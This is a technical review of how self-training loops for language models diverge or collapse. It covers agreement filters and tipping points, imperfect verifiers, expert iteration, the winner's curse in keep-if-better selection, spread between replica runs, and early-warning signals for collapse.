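If two runs start on the same side of the tipping point, their probabilities move apart at first and then converge. Runs that start at 0.51 and 0.52 are about 15 percentage points apart after five rounds, but both are above 99% after eight. The gap between their log-odds keeps growing, so an experimenter who measured log-odds would report growth long after the two models had begun to give the same answer.

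Other agreement rules change the speed but not the tipping point. Requiring three matching answers triples the log-odds each round. Taking the majority of three answers gives an exponent of ln 1.5, or 0.41, near 50%. The equation for this majority rule also appears in a model of public opinion in which people meet in groups of three and adopt the majority view. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes that model's tipping point at 50% and how a shared prejudice can move it.

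A small preference in the filter has a similar effect in a self-training loop. If an agreement filter also favours the first answer by 5%, the tipping point moves from 50% to 48.8%. When the first answer starts at 49.5%, its share reaches 71% after five rounds with the preference and falls to 35% without it. The preference reverses the direction of any loop that starts between 48.8% and 50%, although on its own it would hardly matter over five rounds.

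When the sample is small, chance can easily decide which answer the loop favors. If the model generates 100 pairs of answers, about 50 pairs match, and the first answer's share of those has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If that answer starts with a 51% share, it falls below 50% in the first round about a third of the time. With 10,000 pairs, this happens about 0.2% of the time.

The tipping point is lower for questions with many possible answers, because the correct answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and ten wrong answers have 6% each, the agreement filter raises the correct answer to 82% in one round. Agreement filters are therefore riskier when a model keeps making the same mistake than when its mistakes are scattered.

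### How well the self-agreement model fits real training

The closest match in the literature is *Co-RL* (2026), which analyses reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It proves that when there is one correct and one incorrect answer, a 50% probability of the correct answer is an unstable balance. Training raises that probability if it is above 50% and lowers it if it is below. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) also describes lock-in in majority-vote training and places the decisive period near the start.

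Keeping a fixed reference model can limit the damage. In the analysis in *SIMIT* (2026) of models that process images and text, a wrong majority still pushes the correct answer below its initial probability. But when the rewards act relative to a fixed model, further updates alone don't push that probability towards zero. Using a fixed reference rather than an updated one resembles restarting a loop rather than continuing it.

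The simple equation ignores that real models also learn from other questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) followed 66 hard mathematics problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority was right on 13 of them, about three times as many changes as sampling noise alone would produce. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the model must have improved by practicing on others. An initially wrong majority can therefore become right, but the result doesn't show what happens when the loop trains directly on its own wrong answer to a question.

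In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on its own votes. The model collapsed with all three random seeds, but at different times, so chance seems to have affected when it collapsed more than whether it did. That would fit training that repeatedly pushes the model in one direction better than training where small differences decide whether it collapses, though three runs are too few to rule out other outcomes.

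### Verifiers that let some errors through

A verifier is a person, program or model that judges whether a generated answer is good enough to keep. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a verifier has to be. Let φ be the probability that it keeps a correct answer and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, they prove that training succeeds completely if the generator's error rate is below

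p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and fails completely if it is above. The formula marks the point at which wrong answers start to outnumber correct ones in the filtered data. Without a verifier p* is 50%, and with a perfect one it is 100%.

Near this threshold, a slightly different filter can reverse the result, and in a loop, a single round would determine the outcome. Suppose 60% of the generated answers are wrong and the verifier keeps every correct one. If it also keeps 66% of the wrong answers, p* is 60.2% and the next model learns the right rule. If it keeps 68%, p* is 59.5% and the next model learns the opposite rule.

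With finite data and a more realistic task, the change was gradual. Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, then used its answers to train new models from scratch. They varied how many wrong answers got past the verifier and averaged the results over five seeds. Accuracy rose steadily as the verifier improved, and nearly doubled with a perfect one. The new model began to beat the original when p* was about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping roughly 54% of wrong answers. The original model was wrong about 80% of the time, so the theory's threshold is only a rough guide here. The experiment stopped after one retraining, so it can't show whether small differences between verifiers grow.

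A weaker model can be the better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on news summaries that it had written itself. Selecting the summaries by Llama-2's own perplexity gave better results than selecting them with a fine-tuned Llama-3, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. A developer who switches to a stronger verifier model partway through a self-training loop could therefore make the selection worse.

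Small changes have smoother effects in filters that try to separate human text from generated text. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for how such a filter changes the share of real data. If 10% of the text is real, and the filter keeps 90% of the real text and half of the generated text, the real share rises to 16.7%. If it keeps 49% of the generated text instead, the real share rises to 16.9%. In their model, this small change has no threshold to cross, and a one-off difference between two runs would shrink by about 17% a round in either case.

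### Filters compared over several rounds

Guo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the effect of a filter builds up. They ran their restarting loop with no filter, with a random 70% of the passages, and with the 70% scored highest for quality, using five seeds each. A larger model scored each passage by whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

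Random filtering made almost no difference. After ten rounds, the measure of how systematically sentence form follows meaning was 0.33 with the random filter and 0.31 without a filter, well within the noise. With the quality filter it was 0.48. Keeping fewer texts was therefore not enough, and the effect depended on which texts the filter kept. The gap to the unfiltered runs developed as follows:

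| Round | No filter | Quality filter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The gap grew 17-fold between rounds one and ten. The filter acted in every round, so simple accumulation can explain most of this growth without an exponential process. A constant increase of 0.017 a round would give gaps of about 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.17, quite close to the measured ones. The quality filter also slowed other changes without stopping them. Irregular verb forms declined by 15% over ten rounds, compared with 43% without the filter.

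Even the unfiltered runs had a filter built into their sampling. Guo and colleagues generated text with top-p sampling at 0.95, a common setting that considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. According to *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), training on exact samples from a model's full distribution would not systematically push the next model in any direction. Cutting off improbable tokens makes the next model more certain, and the same cut-off then excludes more tokens. In the paper's standard loop, the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, fell by 60% in four rounds. That loop also trained twice on every text, so the cut-off was not the only cause.

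Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects from filtering in larger models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, they trained versions of OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights on a billion tokens of their own text per round, carrying the weights over from one round to the next. Without a filter, average test scores fell in each of the three rounds for both models and all three prompting methods. The smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0.

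Nakamura and colleagues then generated three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without a filter. They tested these filters only in the first round, so the results don't show whether the differences would add up over later rounds. A real difference of 0.4 points a round could become four points after ten rounds, as in the fixed-preference model. But the 0.4 points may be noise, since they report no repeat runs of the filters.

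Differences between random seeds can easily hide the effect of a filter. Xu and colleagues compared three selection rules over three rounds with the same amount of data, and counted how many problems each model lost for every problem it gained. For one rule, this ratio ranged from 0.55, a net gain in solved problems, to 1.53, a net loss, depending on the training seed. With only one run per rule, they would have wrongly concluded that filtering by majority vote damages a model less than filtering by correct answers.

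### A slightly different threshold

A targeted search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that changes a filter threshold slightly and follows the effect over repeated rounds. Researchers have compared widely spaced thresholds, usually by the final result. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) varied how uncertain a model could be about a programming problem before the filter dropped it. Performance was best at a cut-off of 0.3 and declined with stricter or more lenient ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a model vote several times on whether its own answer is correct, and finds that a higher vote threshold makes these judgments more accurate.

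Judging by the fixed-preference model, a slight change to a filter would usually have little effect. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve, and texts of kind A score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average than texts of kind B. Keeping the top 70% then raises the odds of A by about 5.1% a round, and keeping the top 71% raises them by about 4.9%. If A and B start out equally common, A makes up 62.2% of the texts after ten rounds with the first filter and 61.8% with the second. A much stricter filter that keeps only the top 5% raises the odds by about 23% a round, which takes A to roughly 89% after ten rounds.

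If an agreement rule were added, the change from 70% to 71% would decide the outcome only for loops that start within a range about 0.04 percentage points wide at the tipping point. Filters based on votes can be more sensitive because their scores move in steps. With eight votes per answer, raising the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.62 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.62 to 0.63 removes every answer that received exactly five votes.

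An experimenter could test this in a loop like Guo and colleagues' by running two copies with the same random draws, one keeping 70% of the passages and the other 71%. With independent runs, detecting a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 points after ten rounds would take about 100 loops at each threshold, even if sampling were the only source of noise.

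## Expert iteration and keep-if-better selection

A filter that checks solutions against known answers can't entrench a common wrong answer, as a filter based on the model's agreement with itself can. But chance still affects much of what the model learns, because it can learn only from the problems it happens to solve.

### Solve, check, train

Expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own successful attempts, goes back to a 2017 program by Anthony, Tian and Barber that learned to play the board game Hex. A slow search through possible moves acted as the expert, and a neural network learned to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network then guided the next search.

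With language models, expert iteration replaces the search with sampling many solutions and checking them. Zelikman and colleagues did this in 2022 with STaR, which trains a model on the written reasoning that led it to correct answers. Gulcehre and colleagues introduced ReST in 2023, which selects outputs by a learned score. Singh and colleagues soon adapted ReST to mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

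*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) uses a typical recent version of the loop. The model writes eight solutions to every training problem, an acceptance rule selects which to keep, and training continues from the previous round's model. Xu and colleagues tested a version of STaR in which Qwen3-8B writes four solutions per problem and trains on at most one correct solution to each. Three rounds raised its accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points across three seeds.

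Other recent loops let the model repair its failures. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to turn programming tasks into formal conditions that a computer can check. The model compiles its output and can revise it up to 8 times, or 16 in the last round. Over three rounds, the loop accepted 4,960 of 12,225 such attempts. The theorem prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) keeps revising its last failed proof until it succeeds or uses up its budget, then trains on the successes.

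### A problem solved 2% of the time

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. In eight attempts, it has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of finding at least one correct solution. If it finds one, training on that solution might raise its success rate to 30%, which would give it a 94% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts in the next round. If it finds none, the problem adds nothing to the training data, and the success rate stays near 2% unless training on other problems changes it.

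With 200 such problems, each run would solve about 30 in the first round, give or take five. Two runs with independent draws would have only four or five solved problems in common. Their average scores would still be almost the same, because each would have learned about 30 problems.

Later rounds give the model more chances to solve the missed problems. If its success rate on them stays at 2%, 38% of them enter the training data within three rounds and 80% within ten, so the two runs slowly become more alike. But training can also make rare solutions rarer. If every round without a success cuts the rate by a quarter, a problem has only a 47% chance of ever entering the training data, and two independent runs would differ permanently on about half of these problems.

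Some evidence suggests that problems a model almost never solves stay out of reach. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), reinforcement learning rarely fixed the kinds of problem that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, and neither more training nor a different reward changed this. Xu and colleagues looked at 22 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Their version of STaR clearly improved the model on two of them, while training on a stronger model's solutions improved it on 8 to 11. None of these problems were in the training data, so the comparison measures how well learning carries over to new problems. It doesn't directly test whether training problems the model misses stay out of reach.

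### More samples, hints and resets

Drawing more samples makes runs more alike on problems of a given difficulty. The table shows the chance of finding at least one correct solution.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Two runs disagree most often on problems where the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 50%. With eight attempts, these are problems the model solves about 8% of the time, and with 64 attempts, about 1% of the time. More samples therefore move the disagreement to harder problems. Whether total disagreement falls depends on how many problems the model solves very rarely.

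A developer could also spend the extra attempts only on unsolved problems, as the theorem prover does. When the model fails a problem, STaR instead gives it the correct answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer. The problem can then enter the training data without the model having to solve it by chance.

Resetting to the base model each round, as STaR does, probably helps less. Suppose one twin solved the 2% problem in the first round and the other didn't. In a restarting loop that trains only on the newest solutions, the first twin has a 94% chance of solving the problem again in the next round, and the second has a 15% chance. The gap between their chances of having the problem in the training data therefore shrinks to 79% of its previous size each round. In a continuing loop where solved problems stay solved, it shrinks to 85%. After ten more rounds, 10% of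 the gap remains with resets and 20% without them.

Resets also create new differences. In the 6% of cases in which the first twin fails to solve its problem again, the next model's success rate on that problem drops back to 2%. Keeping every correct solution from earlier rounds would prevent this.

Chance also affects which solutions pass the checker. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* gives an example of a solution that reaches the right answer, 45, but includes the step 9 × 5 = 50. Checking only the answer would let it pass, so the loop in that paper recalculates every step. Lucky guesses matter most for hard problems. If a model solves a problem properly 2% of the time and guesses the right answer 1% of the time, a third of the solutions that pass an answer-only check are lucky guesses. If it solves the problem properly 60% of the time and guesses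 at the same rate, lucky guesses make up fewer than 2% of the solutions that pass.

### Keeping a change only if it scores better

Some loops test each change and keep it only if it raises a score. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to trained weights. An agent (a language model that can run programs and use tools) diagnoses a model's errors, chooses data and settings, and trains a candidate. The candidate replaces the current model only if it scores better on a validation set, a group of questions reserved for such decisions. In at most three rounds, the system raised a small base model's scores on 13 tasks by an average of 17 points.

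The validation set can be very small. Yao and colleagues reserve about 15% of each test for it, which is only four or five problems on a 30-problem mathematics competition. A lucky validation score could make the loop keep the wrong model, but it doesn't inflate the reported gains, because they are measured on the other 85%.

The most detailed study of this rule is Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). Their loops edit a model's instructions rather than train its weights. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its instruction for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests or solving word problems. The loop scores all four on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The statistics of selection also apply to trained models, but the effects may differ in size.

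### The winner's curse

The version with the highest score is often both good and lucky, so its score usually overstates how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Let s be the standard deviation of the true differences between the candidates, and e the standard deviation of the measurement noise that is specific to each one. Hu and Tang's formula for the average overstatement of the best candidate's gain simplifies to

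κ·e²/√(s² + e²).

The constant κ is the average of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, so comparing more candidates increases the overstatement. The formula assumes normally distributed errors and a fresh selection set each time.

Suppose the candidates' true quality varies by 3 points, and a 16-item test adds 5.6 points of noise. The top-scoring candidate's measured gain then overstates its true gain by about 5.1 points. With 256 items, the noise falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

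Rejecting candidates that score worse than the current version adds to the problem when most changes are harmful. A candidate that is truly 5 points worse, measured with a noise of 5 points, appears better 16% of the time. In those cases, it appears 2.6 points better on average, so its score is 7.6 points too high.

In Hu and Tang's loops, the first round usually improved on a one-sentence starting instruction, but most later changes were harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions beat the current one on 600 held-out questions. In the main study, which ran each setting with eight seeds, loops with 16 selection items ended with a selection score 13 to 20 points above the held-out score, compared with 1 to 5 points for loops with 256 items. In one loop that sorted bank requests, the reported gain averaged 12.5 points, although the instructions had become 0.6 points worse.

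The size of the selection set can also affect how much replica runs differ. For the smaller model on question classification, the average held-out gain was 13.7 points with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. The standard errors imply a standard deviation between runs of about 8 points with 16 items and 2 with 256. For the larger model, the standard deviation was about 2 points at both sizes, so a small selection set doesn't always make runs differ more.

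A keep-if-better rule can turn a small difference into a large one. With 16 items, one changed answer moves the score by 6.25 points, which is enough to reverse a decision, and every later version then builds on a different instruction. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a system that edits its own written workflow. Two consecutive versions were byte-identical, and both runs recorded the same random seed. The first run won all six comparisons with a fixed reference, but the second got stuck repeating the same action and lost all six.

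### When a lucky version blocks better ones

The winner's curse also affects later decisions if the loop reuses its selection set. Suppose the current instruction is right 60% of the time overall but got 12 of the 16 selection items right. A better candidate, right 65% of the time, must get at least 13 right to replace it. If the two scores are independent, the candidate has a 13% chance of doing so. If the current instruction had scored a more typical 10, the chance would be 49%.

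Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The current version's lucky score raises the bar for every new candidate. Two runs could keep different instructions for many rounds because a different instruction received a lucky score early in each run. Lock-in isn't necessarily permanent, because each new candidate is another chance to beat the current version. Lock-in can also protect the loop from harmful changes that look good by luck.

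The evidence for lock-in is indirect. With 16 items in the selection set, the measured gain from replacing an already selected version was overstated by 5.2 points on average, about half of the 9.7 points expected with a fresh set. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because the old version's luck on the set lowers the new version's measured gain. But the new version may share some of that luck, and Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. When they drew a new selection set every round, in one setting with three seeds, the final gain didn't improve.

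Hu and Tang also tried three stricter rules for accepting a change. One used a significance test on the items that the two versions answered differently. A Bayesian rule combined the scores with an estimate from earlier runs of how good new versions usually are. Under the third rule, the version that won on half of the selection set had to win again on the other half.

None of these rules reliably improved the final held-out score. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below accepting the best score, and the two-half rule ended 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant. On question classification, the significance test lowered the score by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, presumably because it rejected real improvements along with lucky ones.

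A larger selection set raised the real gain on question classification but not on word problems. A developer can get an unbiased estimate of progress by scoring the first and latest versions on items that the loop never uses. Hu and Tang did this with 64 items, which removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### How far replica runs spread

The spread between replica runs varies a lot between kinds of self-improvement. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, where a model writes its own questions and trains on them for several rounds, the standard deviation across three seeds was at most 1.2 points on any benchmark. The evaluated model uses weights averaged over roughly the last 20 training steps, which may remove some of the noise. *Dr. Free* (2026) reports similarly small values for a self-trained search agent, about 0.6 points with three billion weights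 and 0.1 with seven billion.

The spread was often larger when agents ran the training. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses datasets and training settings for a small model over five rounds. Most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points. The largest was 6.9 points, for the programming scores of models trained by the agent Codex. Those models scored an average of 1.2 points below the starting model, but with a spread that large, three runs can't show whether Codex usually raises or lowers the score.

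These agents also decide whether to continue from an earlier model or restart from the base. The agent that restarted most often, in 67% of its rounds, ran only once per base model, so we can't tell whether restarting narrowed the spread.

Even the contrast between 1.2 and 6.9 points is uncertain, because with three runs, a measured standard deviation of 1.2 is compatible with a true value of up to about 7.5. Consistently low values across several benchmarks make a value that high unlikely for *On-Policy Self-Training*, but measuring the difference precisely would take more seeds, as the seed-count formula implies.

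A single round can separate replicas. In Xu and colleagues' majority-vote training, which collapsed with every seed, all three runs received the same problems in the same order. They scored between 17.6% and 18.3% on competition problems before the first update, and 21%, 0% and 30% after it. The seed changed only the starting values of the small trainable add-on, the training order and the sampled answers.

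Loops can also diverge without any training. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied web-browsing agents that store written lessons from earlier tasks. On one group of tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs with the same setup was 4.4 points without this memory and 7.8 with it. The spread increased in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of them. Estimates from three runs are so noisy that chance alone would produce an increase of more than half in about 7 of 24 comparisons. The results therefore support the idea that memory amplifies differences between runs, but don't prove it.

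Task order had a clearer effect. One memory method improved the agent by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, but made it 4.5 points worse when the same tasks came in a random order. Ye and colleagues also found stored lessons that couldn't work, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent had only a browser.

The number of rounds can vary too if the model decides when to stop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, with no change to their weights. Asked to make itself happier, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after 2, 3 and 10 versions in three runs with the same setup, and Grok-4 stopped after 6, 6 and 20. With no assigned goal, Gemini-3 Pro stopped after 4 versions in one run and 15 in another, and reached the limit of 20 in the third without stopping.

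The choice of model mattered even more than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped by itself in all nine of its runs, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. Claude Opus 4.5 was also much more selective, discarding 72% of its drafts compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue, and the model was still making changes after 101 versions.

### Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

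Two models that each solve 70% of a set of test problems may solve exactly the same ones, or their results may differ on as many as 60% of the set. In expert iteration, those differences carry over to the next round, because each model trains on solutions to the problems it solved.

Even in a single run, results on individual problems can change a lot while average accuracy rises. In Xu and colleagues' version of STaR, accuracy on 1,163 problems rose by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems that it had usually solved before training. Chance alone produced a median of 8 such losses in repeated tests of an untrained model scored the same way.

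A little evidence also suggests that replicas learn to solve different problems. Xu and colleagues trained three models on a stronger model's solutions, and the models scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 33.5% on competition problems. Of the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the models improved on three, four and two respectively, and on five different problems in total. The total would have been four if the other two models had improved only on problems that the model with four also improved on. These numbers are tiny, and the models didn't train on their own solutions, so there is still no direct comparison of replicas in expert iteration.

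Runs can also reach similar scores with quite different training data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, when the same agent worked twice on the same base model, an average of only 23% of the datasets used in either run were used in both. If each run had picked 20 datasets, they would have seven or eight in common.

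## Signals that could detect divergence early

Two runs can get the same test score while already training on different solutions, so a developer who waits for the scores to differ will notice the divergence late. An earlier signal would leave time to stop a run, add human text or return to a saved model. Researchers have proposed several signals, some borrowed from ecology and climate science, but have tested few on language-model loops.

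### Degrading runs and separating runs

A measure of whether a run is getting worse may not show whether two runs are moving apart. A diversity score would have shown that Liu and Han's runs with seeds 42 and 43 were both degrading, but not that they were repeating different phrases. The distance between two runs is also not enough to detect degradation, because it can stay small while both lose the same rare words and can be large when neither is degrading.

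Even for a single run, a broad average can hide the damage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models for six rounds on small pictures of clothing and bags, adding noise to some of the generated images (*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*). At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other pictures as bags, which made up for the lost ones in the count.

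Perplexity can mislead a developer who measures it on the model's own text. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It*, perplexity measured this way fell from 41.2 to 13.1 over ten rounds of self-training, which looks like an improvement, but question marks became 92% rarer and the subjunctive 53% rarer.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for signs that a system is close to a tipping point. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that the same signs may appear in systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate. The best-known sign is critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains that near some tipping points, the forces that return a system to its resting state weaken, so the system recovers more slowly from each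 small disturbance. The effects of successive disturbances then overlap, so the system varies more and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely.

The linear gap model gives the size of the effect if the gap now stands for one run's distance from its resting state. The gap's long-run variance is again σ²/(1 − a²), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between successive rounds, equals a. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) also derives the recovery time, which is the −1/ln(a) rounds a disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its original size.

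| Multiplier a | Long-run variance, with σ = 1 | Autocorrelation | Rounds to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.99 | 99 |

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold. This could happen in a self-training loop if human text gradually became scarcer. In the "while" and "whilst" loop, a equals the share of generated text, so it would rise this much if the share of human text fell from half to a tenth. But that loop has no tipping point. With no human text, a reaches 1 and the runs wander. Slowing down therefore shows that a loop is correcting deviations more weakly, but a sudden change need not follow.

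The method has worked in at least one large field experiment. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. Because both lakes had the same weather, the second lake served the same purpose as an undisturbed twin in a self-training experiment.

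### Why the warning may not come

Most self-training experiments are too short for this method. With ten rounds, an estimate of the autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.3 (one divided by the square root of ten). The difference between estimates from ten early rounds and ten later ones has a standard error of about 0.4, as large as the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 that the developer hopes to detect. Variance is also hard to estimate from one run. When a is 0.9, successive rounds are so similar that ten of them are about as informative about the variance as one independent measurement.

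Other fields have far more data. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, simulated systems in which an outside condition worsens step by step, and took 100 measurements at each of up to 50 steps. His method checks whether the variance rises linearly or accelerates as theory predicts near a tipping point. It detected the approaching tipping point in all 100 runs of the main test system, but estimated its location with only moderate accuracy. By design, the method can't give a warning before the tenth step. In a self-training loop that changed slightly every round, each round would be one step, and the experiment would often end at the tenth.

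A self-training loop may also lack the slowly changing condition that the method depends on. In a lake, nutrients or predators build up while the ecosystem stays near its resting state. In a loop with a fixed recipe, the conditions stay constant while the model changes. Under the agreement filter, for example, the multiplier near the tipping point is 2 from the first round and does not gradually approach 1. Slowing down is more plausible when a condition does change gradually, such as the share of generated text on the web.

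Chance can also push a loop over a boundary with no gradual change beforehand. In Xu and colleagues' majority-vote training, a single update drove three replicas far apart, so no measure taken once a round could have given a warning. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that variance doesn't always rise before a transition and that some sudden transitions may have no warning signs. Even where signs exist, the transition may happen before they can be detected. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* reports that once this system of ocean currents is close enough to its threshold, the average wait for a random collapse is shorter than the period of data needed to detect the trend.

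Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, go further and argue that collapse in self-training is abrupt and can't produce these warnings. Their formulas seem to contradict this. In their model, each round raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the sampling temperature, and then mixes in a share β of varied outside data. Near an even mixture of tokens, one round multiplies a small deviation by (1 − β)/T. With 10% outside data, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 raises this multiplier from 0.9 to 1, so deviations fade more and more slowly, which is critical slowing down. The drop in diversity that follows may well be abrupt, as it was in their tests on a tiny transformer with a 50-token vocabulary, but a warning can still come before an abrupt drop.

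In language-model training, the clearest peak in variance seems to come at the transition rather than before it. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) tracked problems on which a model's accuracy jumped during training, and found that the length of its solutions varied most around the jump. This peak helps identify a transition afterwards, but a developer could have seen the jump in the accuracy itself.

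### Replica runs in place of a long history

Ten replicas measured in the same round give ten independent values, unlike ten successive rounds of one run, so the spread among replicas can stand in for the variance over time. Detecting a fourfold difference in variance with the usual 5% test and 80% power still takes roughly 17 replicas in each condition.

Replicas start from the same model and have to separate at first, so a growing spread isn't a warning in itself. If a is 0.5, their variance rises from 1 after the first round to 1.3 after the third and then stays level. If a is 0.9, it rises from 1 to 2.5 after three rounds and 4.6 after ten. The developer has to look for a spread that keeps growing after it should have levelled off, which takes more rounds.

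### Pushing a run on purpose

A developer can create a disturbance deliberately instead of waiting for a random one. They save the model and its data after some round, add a small batch of text with a particular trait to a copy, and continue the copy with the same random draws as the original. The original run serves as the comparison, so the only extra computation is a few rounds for the copy. If the added text raises the trait score by 10 points, 2.5 points remain after two rounds when a is 0.5, and 8.1 when a is 0.9. These two results are easy to tell apart if reruns of the loop differ by only a point.

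When a loop is stable, the recovery rate is the growth exponent with its sign reversed, but a developer measuring recovery can choose the size and timing of the disturbance. A deliberate push can be large enough to stand out from rounding noise, and the developer can repeat it at rounds two, four and six to see whether recovery is slowing. The push has to change a trait that matters, because extra superstition may fade quickly in a loop where extra flattery persists.

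Fast recovery from a small push also doesn't show that a tipping point is far away. Suppose the agreement filter starts with a 60% probability for the first answer. A push down to 55% delays the rise by only about a round: the probability is back at 60% after one round and reaches 96% after four. A push down to 49% sends the loop to the other answer. Finding the boundary requires pushes of several sizes.

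In the closest experiment so far, difficulty in recovering gave no early warning of collapse. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, took models from four rounds of one collapsing loop and briefly trained each on data with 0.5% real text. The models from rounds two and four recovered to perplexities of 64 and 57, and those from rounds six and eight only to 92 and 124. Recovery became harder in round six, when collapse typically became visible in that set-up. With 10% real text and four times as many steps, all four models recovered to between 37 and 41, so the damage was still reversible. However, the experiment tested repair after many rounds of damage, not how a loop responds to a small push.

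### Entropy on fixed examples

Entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, is the best-tested early signal in a language-model loop. Zhang measured it on the same 2,000 prompts each round, so differences between prompts couldn't be mistaken for changes in the model. The loop trained a small transformer on simple children's stories, with the share of generated text rising from a quarter in round one to 100% from round four onward.

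In each of five runs, Zhang compared the round in which entropy fell below half its starting value with the round in which perplexity on held-out stories rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed there. The median was round four for the entropy drop and round six for the perplexity rise. Zhang reports that the entropy drop came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles imply that both happened in the same round in at least one run.

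Some of this lead may come from the choice of thresholds. If entropy fell and perplexity rose by a factor of 1.4 every round, entropy would pass its twofold threshold in round three and perplexity its fivefold threshold in round five, even though both were changing at the same rate. The alarm also came in the first round that used only generated text, so a developer could have known from the schedule alone when to be careful. The loop also sampled at temperature 0.7 and cut off improbable tokens, both of which lower entropy directly.

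A second experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text shows the timing in more detail:

| Round | Entropy, no fixed real share | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

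In the run without a fixed share of real text, entropy started to fall while perplexity was still improving. But it fell below half only in round four, which made the threshold a late alarm because perplexity had already doubled. In the run with 10% real text, entropy fell below half by round two, but this was a false alarm because no collapse followed. Perplexity peaked at 34.0 and ended slightly below where it had started.

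The threshold can also miss damage. In the loop that lost its question marks, the model's perplexity on its own samples fell from 41.2 to 13.1. That perplexity is roughly the exponential of the model's entropy, so entropy fell by only about 31%, and an alarm set for a 50% drop would probably never have gone off.

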